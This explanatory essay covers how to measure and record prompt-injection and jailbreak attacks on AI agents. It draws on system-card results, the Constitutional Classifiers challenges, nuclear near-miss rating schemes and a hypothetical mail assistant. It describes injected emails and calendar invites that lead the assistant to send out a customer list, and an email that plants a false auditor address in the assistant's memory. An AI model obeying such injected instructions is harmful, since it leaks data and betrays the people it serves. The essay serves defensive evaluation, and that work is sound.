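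A graded test in Anthropic's September 2026 card measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media, so the model is the attacker's tool, not the target. A rubric awards up to 32 points, and Anthropic reports the median of eight runs at the highest difficulty. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) with reduced safety training scored 29.5 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, while the fully trained model refused the task. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had scored 24.0 and 23.5. A pass/fail test with a pass mark of 20 would not have shown this improvement, because both models would have passed.

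But testers who use points must still decide what counts as dangerous. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive even though the scores fell within the range it associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. The model was near the top of the scale, so the test could no longer separate capability levels near the threshold, and its simulated users couldn't show whether real people would be persuaded. Reporting a median also leaves out the best run, which matters because an attacker may need only one campaign to work.

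### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even a success rate of 0.5 per cent gives an attacker about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Real test results depart from this formula. For the Opus 4.5 card, Gray Swan measured the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using attacks from a public competition that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results as 4.7, 33.6 and 63 per cent. Anthropic's card shows its results only in charts, one for indirect prompt injection and another that adds direct attacks by the user. The Decoder's figures could come from either chart, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the formula.

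If attempts were independent, a success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt would rise to about 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The first prediction is fairly close, but the second is much too high. The most likely reason is that 4.7 per cent is an average over targets that differ greatly in how easily they are defeated. Attackers quickly defeat the weak ones, so most later attempts are against targets that rarely fail.

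Suppose, as a crude model, that each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success against 63 per cent of targets and no chance against the rest. The overall success rate is then 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after 10 and 63 per cent after 100. These rates almost exactly match the reported figures, but only the match at 10 attempts is evidence for the model, because its parameters were chosen to fit the other two figures.

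That model assumes without evidence that the resistant targets never give way. If they gave way once in 5,000 attempts, the figure at 100 attempts would rise by less than one percentage point, too little to notice. Yet an attacker who made 10,000 attempts on each resistant target would defeat about 86 per cent of them. A test that stops at 100 attempts can show only that some targets are much harder to defeat than others, not that they are safe.

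The September 2026 card has newer figures from a different Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The predictions in this table come from applying the formula to the rate at one attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Predicted at 10 | 15 attempts | Predicted at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
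| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The predictions are again too high, although the gaps are smaller because 15 attempts are too few to exhaust the weak targets. The gap for Fable 5.1 may be due only to rounding. Anthropic's breakdown shows 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 per cent. At that rate, the formula gives 0.7 per cent at 10 attempts and 1.05 per cent at 15, in line with the results. With so few successes, the data can hardly show whether some targets are weaker than others.

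These numbers, though far better than Opus 4.5's 63 per cent, aren't fairly comparable with it because the newer test uses different attacks and scenarios and stops at 15 attempts instead of 100. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it includes.

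The Shade coding tests show most clearly that some targets are harder to break than others, because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26 per cent of the first attacker's attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, the probability of all 200 attempts on a scenario failing would have been a few in a billion, but all 200 failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. With an additional safeguard that scans incoming material for injected instructions, 2.05 per cent of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that rate would break about 39 scenarios, but the attacker broke 18.

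A low success rate per attempt can mean that attacks occasionally succeed in every scenario or that they usually succeed in a few. Highly vulnerable scenarios need individual repair, while limiting the number of attempts may help more if every scenario fails occasionally.

### When every attack fails

If a test makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence, although readers tend to take the result as a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*.

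The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That's a good result, but if each scenario counts as one trial, the true success rate could still be about 2.3 per cent. At that rate, a company whose agents faced a thousand such attacks would see about 23 succeed.

It is often unclear what *n* should be. In the browser test for Fable 5.1, the attacker made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. Counting attempts gives an upper limit on the success rate of about 0.27 per cent, while counting scenarios gives about 2.7 per cent. The larger limit is safer to quote, because the smaller one holds only if the 10 attempts in a scenario are independent. They probably aren't, since a page layout that blocks one attack will often block the next.

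The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Even if many old attacks fail, a new one could still succeed often. The attacks on Fable 5.1's browser came from testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the new one. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Selection can mislead in the same way. In the stronger Shade test, the safety filter sent the requests that looked most like hacking to the older model. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none led to a successful attack. By the rule, this gives an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the success rate, but only for requests that passed the filter. Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the others.

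### Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic ran two large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, in 2024 and 2025, and partial success mattered a great deal in both. These classifiers are filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, using written rules about forbidden subjects. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce answers that its developer has tried to prevent. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question.

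*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over about two months. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten questions, and no participant achieved this.

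Anthropic set that standard beforehand, and it was clear but very demanding of the attackers. Somebody who obtained nine detailed answers would have failed, although even one detailed answer about dangerous weapons may be too many. The paper also reports that no participant met a lower standard, which was to find a universal jailbreak that, on most of the questions, drew out about as much detail as an unprotected model gives. The prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which the headline result didn't reflect.

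Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions arranged as levels. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used what Anthropic called a "borderline" universal jailbreak, and the other two needed different jailbreaks for different levels. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

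The public test had one success under strict pass-or-fail scoring for universal jailbreaks, and four if passing every level by any means counts. Anthropic's breakdown lets readers choose the count that fits their question. "Borderline" is a useful category as long as the record explains which condition the attempt missed. Otherwise, two graders could classify the same jailbreak differently.

The 3/*n* rule suggests that the two results are consistent, because the first test never gave good grounds for believing that no universal jailbreak existed. No successes among 183 participants is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6 per cent of participants, and no successes in 3,000 hours is compatible with up to one per 1,000 hours. The public test produced one universal jailbreak among 339 participants, or 0.3 per cent, and one in 3,700 hours. Both figures are well within those limits,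 though the comparison is rough because the filters, questions and participants had changed.

The choice of denominator also changes how alarming the public result sounds. Four winners among 339 people is more than 1 per cent, while four winning runs among 300,000 chats is about 1 in 75,000. Hours are probably the most useful denominator, since they come closest to measuring the effort an attack would take.

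### What a single rate leaves out

A single overall rate hides differences between the places where an agent works. Fable 5.1's overall rate of 1.0 per cent at 15 attempts combines 4.1 per cent for operating a computer through its screen, 0.3 per cent for coding and 0.0 per cent for using other tools. The 4.1 per cent is the relevant figure for a company that plans to let the model operate office computers. The spread was larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that no attack on it succeeded in the coding test, even with 200 attempts, while in the screen-based test the rate without safeguards was 17.8 per cent at one attempt and 78.6 per cent at 200. In another article, VentureBeat found that the rates for Claude Opus 4.8 varied about tenfold between settings.

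Combining results from different numbers of attempts can also hide how well a safeguard works. In the Opus 4.5 card, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt at a screen-based attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2 to 9.1 per cent. After 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 85.7 per cent of scenarios without safeguards and 92.9 per cent with them. That difference is only one scenario out of 14, so the safeguards probably didn't make the model more vulnerable. But a report that gave only the single-attempt rates would suggest that the safeguards protect against a persistent attacker, and the 200-attempt rates show no sign of that.

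Reports can also leave the denominator unclear. Anthropic's page about prompt injection defences gives an attack success rate of 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 in the browser with improved safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. This appears to be a rate per attempt rather than the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, because the percentage is of the attacks that the model encountered and each bar in the chart represents between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that rate would give an attacker about a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure is probably lower, since attacks succeed more often in some environments than in others, but the percentage alone isn't enough to work out how much lower.

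Counting only the attacks an agent encounters is reasonable, but it gives a higher success rate than counting all planted attacks. If testers plant 100 attacks, the agent encounters 40 and 4 succeed, the success rate is 10 per cent of encountered attacks or 4 per cent of planted attacks. A report should give the number of attacks planted, encountered and successful.

Even a well-documented attack success rate omits how the other attacks failed, and failures are usually most of the data. Two mail assistants might each lose the customer list in 50 of 1,000 test attacks, giving both an attack success rate of 5 per cent. In the other 950 runs, the first assistant ignores the attacker's instructions. The second obeys them, and only a rule restricting outgoing mail keeps the list inside the company. If an administrator relaxes that rule, the second assistant's rate could rise to nearly 100 per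 cent, while the first one's would hardly change.

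## How close did an attack come, and which defences held?

Two near misses can look alike in a log but differ greatly in how close they came to a breach. A team can measure closeness by counting the stages an attack completed, by counting the defences left when it stopped, or by estimating how likely disaster was, given what had already failed. The stage count comes from computer security, while nuclear regulators developed the other two methods for accidents. All three assume defence in depth, which means having several layers of defence so that one failure doesn't let an attack through.

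### Stages completed

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides a computer intrusion into seven stages, called the intrusion kill chain. The right-hand column below applies these stages to the invented mail assistant.

| Stage | Ordinary intrusion | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker picks and researches a target | The attacker learns that the assistant reads mail from strangers |
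| Weaponization | The attacker builds a malicious file | The attacker writes the hidden instructions |
| Delivery | The file reaches the target, often by email | The email reaches the assistant |
| Exploitation | The file runs the attacker's code | The model follows the instructions |
| Installation | The code installs a back door | Usually nothing |
| Command and control | The back door contacts the attacker's server | Usually nothing |
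| Actions on objectives | The attacker steals or damages data | The assistant sends out the customer list |

An intruder has to complete every stage in turn, so a defence that works at any one stage stops the attack. A team that detects an intrusion at the installation stage can assume that delivery and exploitation succeeded, and should work backwards to find out how.

Counting completed stages is misleading for prompt injection, as the empty cells show. An attack on the mail assistant that completes four of seven stages sounds about half finished, but only one step remains. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) sorts attacks on AI systems into 16 tactics, including some specific to AI, such as gaining access to the model. Counting has the same problem with this longer list, because few attacks need every tactic. Naming the last stage completed is better than giving a fraction.

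Investigators also cannot infer what an attack would have met next from where it stopped. Hutchins and colleagues therefore recommend what they call synthesis, which means analysing a blocked intrusion to work out what it would have done if the successful defence had failed.

A case study of three attacks on Lockheed Martin shows why almost-successful attacks are worth documenting. On 3 March 2009 the company detected an email to five employees with a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe's reader software. Adobe had announced the flaw but would not fix it for another week. A second email arrived the next day from the same address, using the same flaw and back door. A third email arrived on 23 March with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. The defenders caught it because it overlapped slightly with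 the earlier attempts, including an internet address that the attacker had used for the second email.

The defenders stopped all three attempts before the attacker could act on any objective, so the three look equally close by that measure, and under the definitions used here they may well all be blocked attempts and not near misses. The third was still much more dangerous than the others. Microsoft released no fix until 12 May, so for seven weeks an attacker who changed the internet address could have sent the same file to computers that had no patch against it. The defenders' best remaining hope was to recognise the back door, which the attacker had reused. They knew all this only because they had analysed a file that had done no harm.

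The company with the mail assistant can do something similar by running a deleted email through a copy of the system with the incoming filter turned off. If the copy sends out the customer list, only the filter prevented a breach. If it doesn't, other layers would probably have stopped the attack.

### Layers left

Nuclear regulators needed a way to rate events in which safety equipment failed but nobody was hurt. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from Level 0 to Level 7, with Three Mile Island at Level 5 and Chernobyl at Level 7. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the scale's designers realised that if they looked only at actual consequences, every harmless event would score zero. They therefore added ratings for damage to defence in depth, up to Level 3.

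For most facilities other than running power reactors, the rater first works out how bad the accident would have been if every safety measure had failed. The rater then counts the independent safety layers left and looks up the basic rating.

| Layers left | Worst case at Levels 5–7 | Worst case at Levels 3–4 | Worst case at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
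| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With this method, a rater identifies what else would have had to fail for the attack to succeed, and can usually do so within days of an event. The method does not use probabilities directly.

Counting the layers is the difficult part. The IAEA expects a layer to fail roughly once in every 100 times it is needed. Two sensors that feed a single interlock count as one layer. Two cooling pumps that can each do the whole job count as two, unless they share a support system that has no backup. Surveillance counts as a layer only if somebody has the means to act on what it finds.

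Raters can also add one level for a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail at once for the same reason. In one of the manual's examples, a voltage surge cut off backup electrical supplies in two of a reactor's four safety trains. The basic rating was Level 1, but the final rating was Level 2 because the same surge could easily have disabled all four.

Applying the scale to attacks is only an analogy, because it was not designed for malicious acts, but its counting rules still work well. Two mail filters count as one layer if both call the same model or if an administrator can turn both off with one setting. A monitor that sends alerts to an unread mailbox does not count as a layer. Most defences around language models would fail the reliability standard, since a filter that misses 10 per cent of attacks fails ten times as often as the IAEA expects of a layer.

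The table suits attacks less well in one respect, because it puts cases with one remaining layer of defence in the same row as cases with none. A company with one working defence is in a much better position than one that, like Amazon, escaped because the attacker made a syntax error.

### The chance of disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures how close an event came to damaging a reactor core by calculating a probability. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have damaged the core if more had gone wrong.

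The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts have a computer model of each plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and the probability of each failure. They mark the equipment that actually failed as failed, leave everything else at its usual probability, allow for the chance that the crew repairs things in time, and calculate the probability of core damage.

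If something happened that the safety systems had to respond to, such as a loss of outside power, the result is a conditional probability, the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was merely out of order and nobody needed it, analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose while the fault lasted. The programme uses three thresholds for either figure:

| Probability, or increase in probability | Label |
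|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

Some plants have a higher threshold for labelling an event that challenged the safety systems a precursor, the lowest label, so that routine shutdowns are excluded. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. This was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

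In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel, along with possible faults in emergency cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that these problems raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama came far closer to damaging the core, which workers kept safe partly with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that in 1982 the NRC put the chance of core damage at 39 per cent if another fire disabled as much equipment.

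Analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have started at any time since the last successful one. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had neither generator during those days, and nobody knew. The same check makes sense for a machine learning system, where a filter may have silently stopped working after an update in the same week that an administrator suspended the approval step for outgoing mail.

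### The mail assistant by numbers

Suppose the company has replaced its rule on attachments with an approval step, in which an employee checks every outgoing message. When each layer is tested separately on the same large batch of attacks, the filter misses 10 per cent of injected instructions, the model obeys 20 per cent of those it sees, and the approval step misses 5 per cent.

If the layers fail independently, an attack gets through with probability 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. An attack that has passed the filter has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. One that has got past both the filter and the model has a 5 per cent chance, fifty times the initial probability. These probabilities are the company's equivalent of the NRC's conditional probability, and they show how much closer an attack came to succeeding if the employee stopped it than if the filter did.

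The NRC's other calculation covers a week in which the approval step was switched off and nobody noticed. In a normal week with 50 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 per cent. Without the approval step, each attack has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, and the weekly chance rises to about 64 per cent. The company should record the lapse as a serious fault even if no attack got through.

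Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that 2 per cent of the attacks get past all three layers, perhaps because they look like a routine request from a supplier. The filter, the model and the employee all check for something suspicious, which these messages don't contain. Tested alone, each layer still has the same failure rate, because these attacks were already among its misses. But about 2 per cent of attacks now get through, twenty times as many as when the layers failed independently.

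The table shows what happens to 10,000 attacks in both versions of the system. In the second version, the layers fail independently on the other 98 per cent of attacks.

| | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Also fool the model | 200 | 347 |
| Also pass the approval step | 10 | 204 |
| Near misses | 990 | 796 |

The more dangerous system has fewer near misses because more of the attacks on it end as breaches, so a falling count of near misses does not prove that security has improved. The useful figure is the percentage of attacks that get past the last layer after reaching it. This is 5 per cent when the layers fail independently and 59 per cent when they share the weakness.

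The company can't tell which version it has from the three separate failure rates, because they are compatible with any overall rate from zero, if no attack beats all three layers, to 5 per cent, if every attack that beats the approval step also beats the other two. To find out, testers can collect 20 attacks that have already beaten the filter and the model, and send them to the approval step. The employee should miss about one if the failures are independent and about 12 if the layers share the weakness, so even this small test would distinguish the two versions.

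### Whether the layers around language models fail independently

Several works from 2025 and 2026 warn against multiplying failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example of ten methods for making AI systems safe, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure. The chance that all ten fail is only 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same multiplication rule and states that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

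Layers of defence can share weaknesses when they rely on the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one generative model writes, defends and tests. If the model tends to overlook a type of flaw, it may introduce that flaw when writing the software, fail to defend against it and miss it in testing, so the three stages provide much less protection than they appear to.

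Buying defence layers from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research in which, when two models from different vendors were both wrong, they agreed more than half the time. It also cites Eckhardt and Lee's older result that separately developed programs tend to fail together simply because some cases are harder than others.

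Suppose two layers each have a chance *θ* of missing a particular attack, with *θ* larger for harder attacks. Even if the layers fail independently on each attack, the chance that both miss an attack chosen at random is the average of *θ*², which equals the square of the average of *θ* plus the variance of *θ*. This is larger than the product of their average miss rates unless every attack is equally hard. For example, if each layer misses half of the subtlest fifth of attacks and none of the rest, its average miss rate is 10 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 per cent, but the chance that both layers miss an attack is 5 per cent.

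Some layers of defence added very little in experiments. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences against jailbreaks. With no defence, one kind of attack succeeded about 74 per cent of the time. A dedicated screening model blocked almost all of these attacks, but five of the other six defences left the success rate within the margin of error of 74 per cent. A company that installed all seven would be relying mainly on the screening model against this attack.

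In the same study, the model that graded the answers sometimes refused to grade them, mostly when the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence and distorted the calculation of how often defences fail together.

When several defences depend on one control, its failure can disable them all. The defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) originally used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection, so that harmless ones would avoid the overhead. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, which then reached the model with no defence. The final design protects every request and adds a check on the answer. But the same model writes and checks the answer, so it could miss the same attack both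 times.

The most encouraging result is in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), where a filter on the model's output prevented every leak of secret information in 15,000 attacks. Several defences that relied on the model's own behaviour still let some secrets out when combined, but the worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for each defence alone. The output filter probably worked largely because it does not rely on the model's behaviour. An attacker who studies the filter might still find a way past it.

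On the evidence so far, defence layers that depend on the same model, the same gate or the same kind of judgement probably fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict. Nobody has a general figure for how much more often. According to *Evaluate the Stack*, the closest earlier measurement covered one open-weight model and single-turn jailbreaks, which leaves out the agents for which layered defences matter most.

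### Routes around a layer

Multiplying the chances of getting past each defence also assumes that every attack meets all of them. An attack graph, a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal, can be used to test that assumption. Each point in the graph is something the attacker has gained, such as a password, and each arrow is a step from one gain to the next.

Suppose the mail assistant also reads calendar invitations, which the incoming filter doesn't screen. An instruction in an invitation has to get past only the model and the approval step. If these fail independently, the attack's chance of success is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 per cent, ten times higher than by email. If the company buys a filter that misses half as many emails, the chance by email falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance by calendar stays at 1 per cent. An attacker who knows about both routes will use the calendar,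 so the new filter gives almost no protection. After a near miss by email, a graph would show the team that the attacker had a better route.

Software can generate such graphs from a description of a network. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) extended one such program, MulVAL, to machine learning. The original program described each computer by its software, services, file permissions and connections, so it barely distinguished altering one file from altering another. But an attacker who alters training data can influence the model's decisions far beyond the computer that stores the data. Bitton and colleagues added these attacks to the graph and asked security experts to rank the features that make them severe.

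A team can also build a graph by hand from an incident. Attack Flow, a tool from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, turns the evidence into a connected diagram. The team marks the steps the attacker completed, then draws the steps that remained and any routes around the layer that held.

ATLAS helps with the next stage because it links attack techniques to mitigations, measures that might prevent them. The team looks up each remaining step and notes which mitigations it already has. If the defence against every step on a route depends on the same mitigation, that mitigation is a possible common cause of failure, and the team should add a different one. The maturity labels help set priorities, since a technique that attackers have used usually deserves attention before one that is only feasible.

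A mitigation on the list may not work. The Center makes a similar point about ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows, the Center found that linking rules to techniques did not show how good the rules were. A team that ticks off ATLAS mitigations without testing them could wrongly assume that they work.

### What to change after a near miss

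Layers should fail for different reasons. A second model that reads incoming mail for suspicious wording adds little to the first, because a well-disguised email may fool both. The company's old rule against sending attachments to unknown addresses depends on the address, so the email's wording can't affect it. The approval step would also improve if the employee saw only the recipient and the attachment, not the assistant's plausible explanation. Different people should control the layers, so that one stolen password can't switch them all off.

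A report should also distinguish barriers that worked from luck, because an attack stopped by luck had no layers of defence left. A barrier is something the defender set up, tests regularly and can expect to have in place for the next attack. The spare parts that helped at Browns Ferry were not a barrier because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, no rule required the warehouse to stock them. The syntax error in the Amazon Q attack was not a barrier either.

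Some defences hold only some of the time. A model that ignores a malicious email on most tries, for example, is a real but weak barrier.

The layers that failed need repair even though a later one held. Suppose the filter missed an email because it couldn't read the format of the instructions. It gives no protection against other emails in that format, so their chance of success is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If the company is satisfied that the approval step worked and doesn't fix the filter, it accepts a tenfold increase in risk from anyone who uses the format again.

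Layers that the attack never reached may also need work. Hutchins and colleagues give an example of a seven-month campaign. In December the defenders block an email and discover that it carries an exploit they have no defence against. In March the attacker reuses the exploit with a new delivery method that gets past the earlier detection. The defenders would have been exposed at this point if they had only blocked the sender in December. By June they have protection at several stages, from weaponization to command and control.

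Adding layers has drawbacks. Every approval takes an employee's time, and an employee who approves hundreds of harmless messages a day may stop reading them carefully. A weak filter would then also weaken the approval step by giving employees more messages to review, so repairing the filter is often better than adding a fourth layer.

### When attackers adapt

An obvious objection to all these percentages is that they are guesswork when the attacker can adapt. Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker can study reports of earlier failures and pick a better time to act. A miss rate of 10 per cent is an average over past attacks, and a competent attacker will send more of the kind that got through. Hutchins and colleagues themselves describe intruders who adjust their methods after each success or failure. The nuclear programmes avoid this problem because INES excludes malicious acts and the NRC's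 precursor programme does not evaluate security-related reports.

Tests of language models support the objection. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one defence leaked secrets in 0.4 per cent of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8 per cent over 277 rounds, as the attacker adapted. The worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on the severity scale. A company that relied on the short test would have underestimated the chance of a breach almost tenfold from this layer alone, and errors in several layers multiply.

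The ranking of near misses may be right even if the exact numbers are wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, the programme aims to "identify, document, and rank" events. Of the 74 precursors it found from 2015 to 2024, two account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each carries about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72, so the two would probably still rank highest if the estimates were off by a factor of two or three.

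For attacks that take the same route, part of the ranking doesn't depend on the estimates. Once an attack has passed a given number of layers, its chance of causing a breach is the share of all attacks that succeed divided by the share that get that far. No more attacks can pass two layers than one, so this chance either stays the same or rises as an attack goes deeper. This is true whether or not the layers fail independently, and however clever the attackers are. For example, an email that the approval step stopped was at least as close to a breach as a similar email that the model ignored.

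Rankings across different attack routes or systems are less reliable. In Anthropic's Shade tests, a stronger attacker reversed the ranking of two Claude models, so a company that relied on results from the first attacker would have spent its repair budget on the wrong system.

Adapting also takes effort, and the March 2009 case suggests that changing every part of an attack at once is difficult. The attacker changed the sender, the file type and the exploit within three weeks, but kept the same back door and one internet address, and the address helped the defenders catch the third email. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that defenders can win if they learn faster than the attacker changes. That seems too optimistic for attacks on a public model, where thousands of people can try different approaches and share what works.

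For most companies, broad bands are a sensible compromise. The mail company could rank its near misses by the number of tested layers remaining, counting two layers that failed for the same reason as one, and then by how much damage a breach would have done. Within the top band, it could estimate the probability of a breach as a range. For an attack that only the approval step stopped, the range would be 5 to 59 per cent until somebody tests whether the layers fail together. Even 5 per cent is high enough to justify fixing the filter.

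## What should the record of a near miss contain?

A team can't rank a near miss by the layers of defence that remained unless somebody recorded them. A good record lets an engineer who wasn't there work out what the attacker did, what stopped the attack, how sure the team is about both, and what the team has fixed since. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several forms, but each covers only part of this information.

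### The fields

The record should first identify the target by listing the version of the model, the instructions its owner gave it, the tools it could use and the settings of each defence. A name like "the mail assistant" is too vague, because the assistant may run on a different model next month, and nobody could then tell whether the old attack still works.

The record should state what access the attacker had beforehand, because that determines how many other people could repeat the attack. Anyone can send an email, but few people have an employee's password or, as in the Amazon Q attack, a token that can change the code. The record should also state the attacker's apparent goal or, if there were several, each goal and its outcome.

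The sequence of steps should come from logs, with a time for each step and a note of which machine's clock supplied it. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical difficulties of incident reporting. If the mail server's clock is 40 seconds fast, the logs may show a malicious email arriving after the assistant acted on it.

For each defence that the attack got past, the team should note whether the attack defeated it or avoided it, so that readers know whether to strengthen the defence or widen its coverage. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in its proposed form for AI security incidents. The developers had trained a model to resist inputs in which no single value changes much. The attack instead kept the total change small, which allowed a few values to change a lot. The example entry describes the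 defence as not circumvented, because it had never covered this kind of attack.

The most important field for a near miss is the defence that held and why it held. The mail company's rule blocked the message because it had an attachment and the address was unknown. If the hidden instructions had told the assistant to paste the customer list into the text of the message, the rule would not have applied and the list would have gone out. Nobody would notice this gap if the record gave only the rule's name. For Amazon Q, the right entry is "none", followed by a description of the attacker's syntax error.

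The team should list the evidence it kept and where it looked without finding anything. "No sign of a leak" means much more after a search of the complete outgoing mail log than after a conversation with two employees.

The record of a near miss should list observations separately from inferences. In the Gemini case, a reader who doubts Google's inference about the sender's purpose could then still use the count of prompts. The record should also give a confidence level and a basis for each inference, because readers can't check a rating of "high" without the basis.

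In the last field, the team records what it repaired and when, how it tested the repair, and what it decided to leave unchanged. The dates show how long the system remained vulnerable to a repeat of the attack.

### What attacks on agents add

One input and one output may be enough to describe an attack on a model that sorts images. But an agent takes many steps, and the harmful one may come long after it reads the malicious text. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out what a report on an attacked agent needs. They recommend recording the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent read, wrote and did leading up to the incident.

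One list of what to record has 17 elements. Some describe the trajectory, such as the messages between agent and user, the model's reasoning text, the origin of outside data, and everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory. Others describe the agent's powers: each tool call with its arguments and response, actions on the operating system, and the identity under which the agent acted. If several agents worked together, the list also includes the messages between them and the rules that coordinated them.

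The record should include a log of what the system wrote to memory, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the malicious email also tells the mail assistant to remember the stranger's address as that of the company's auditor. The sending rule rejects the message and the team deletes the email, so the event looks finished. But the false note, which the log would reveal, is still in the assistant's memory and could mislead it months later.

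Several elements of the record cover both what the design allowed and what happened. The record lists the tools an agent used, to show what the attack did, and the tools it could have used, to show what else the attacker might have tried. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same distinction for autonomy. An agent may be able to publish code on its own, but if a person pressed "approve" on this occasion, that person's decision is part of the explanation.

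The record should give the identity each tool call ran under and the chain of requests that led to it, because one agent may act for another or for a user. If the mail assistant opened the customer list with the sales manager's permissions, the company may need to limit what the assistant can do on her behalf. If it used its own account, that account has too much access.

The record also needs to describe actions at a useful level of detail. A log may show that an agent clicked at a certain point on the screen, but an investigator needs to know that it pressed the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues call this mismatch the semantic gap and consider it an open problem.

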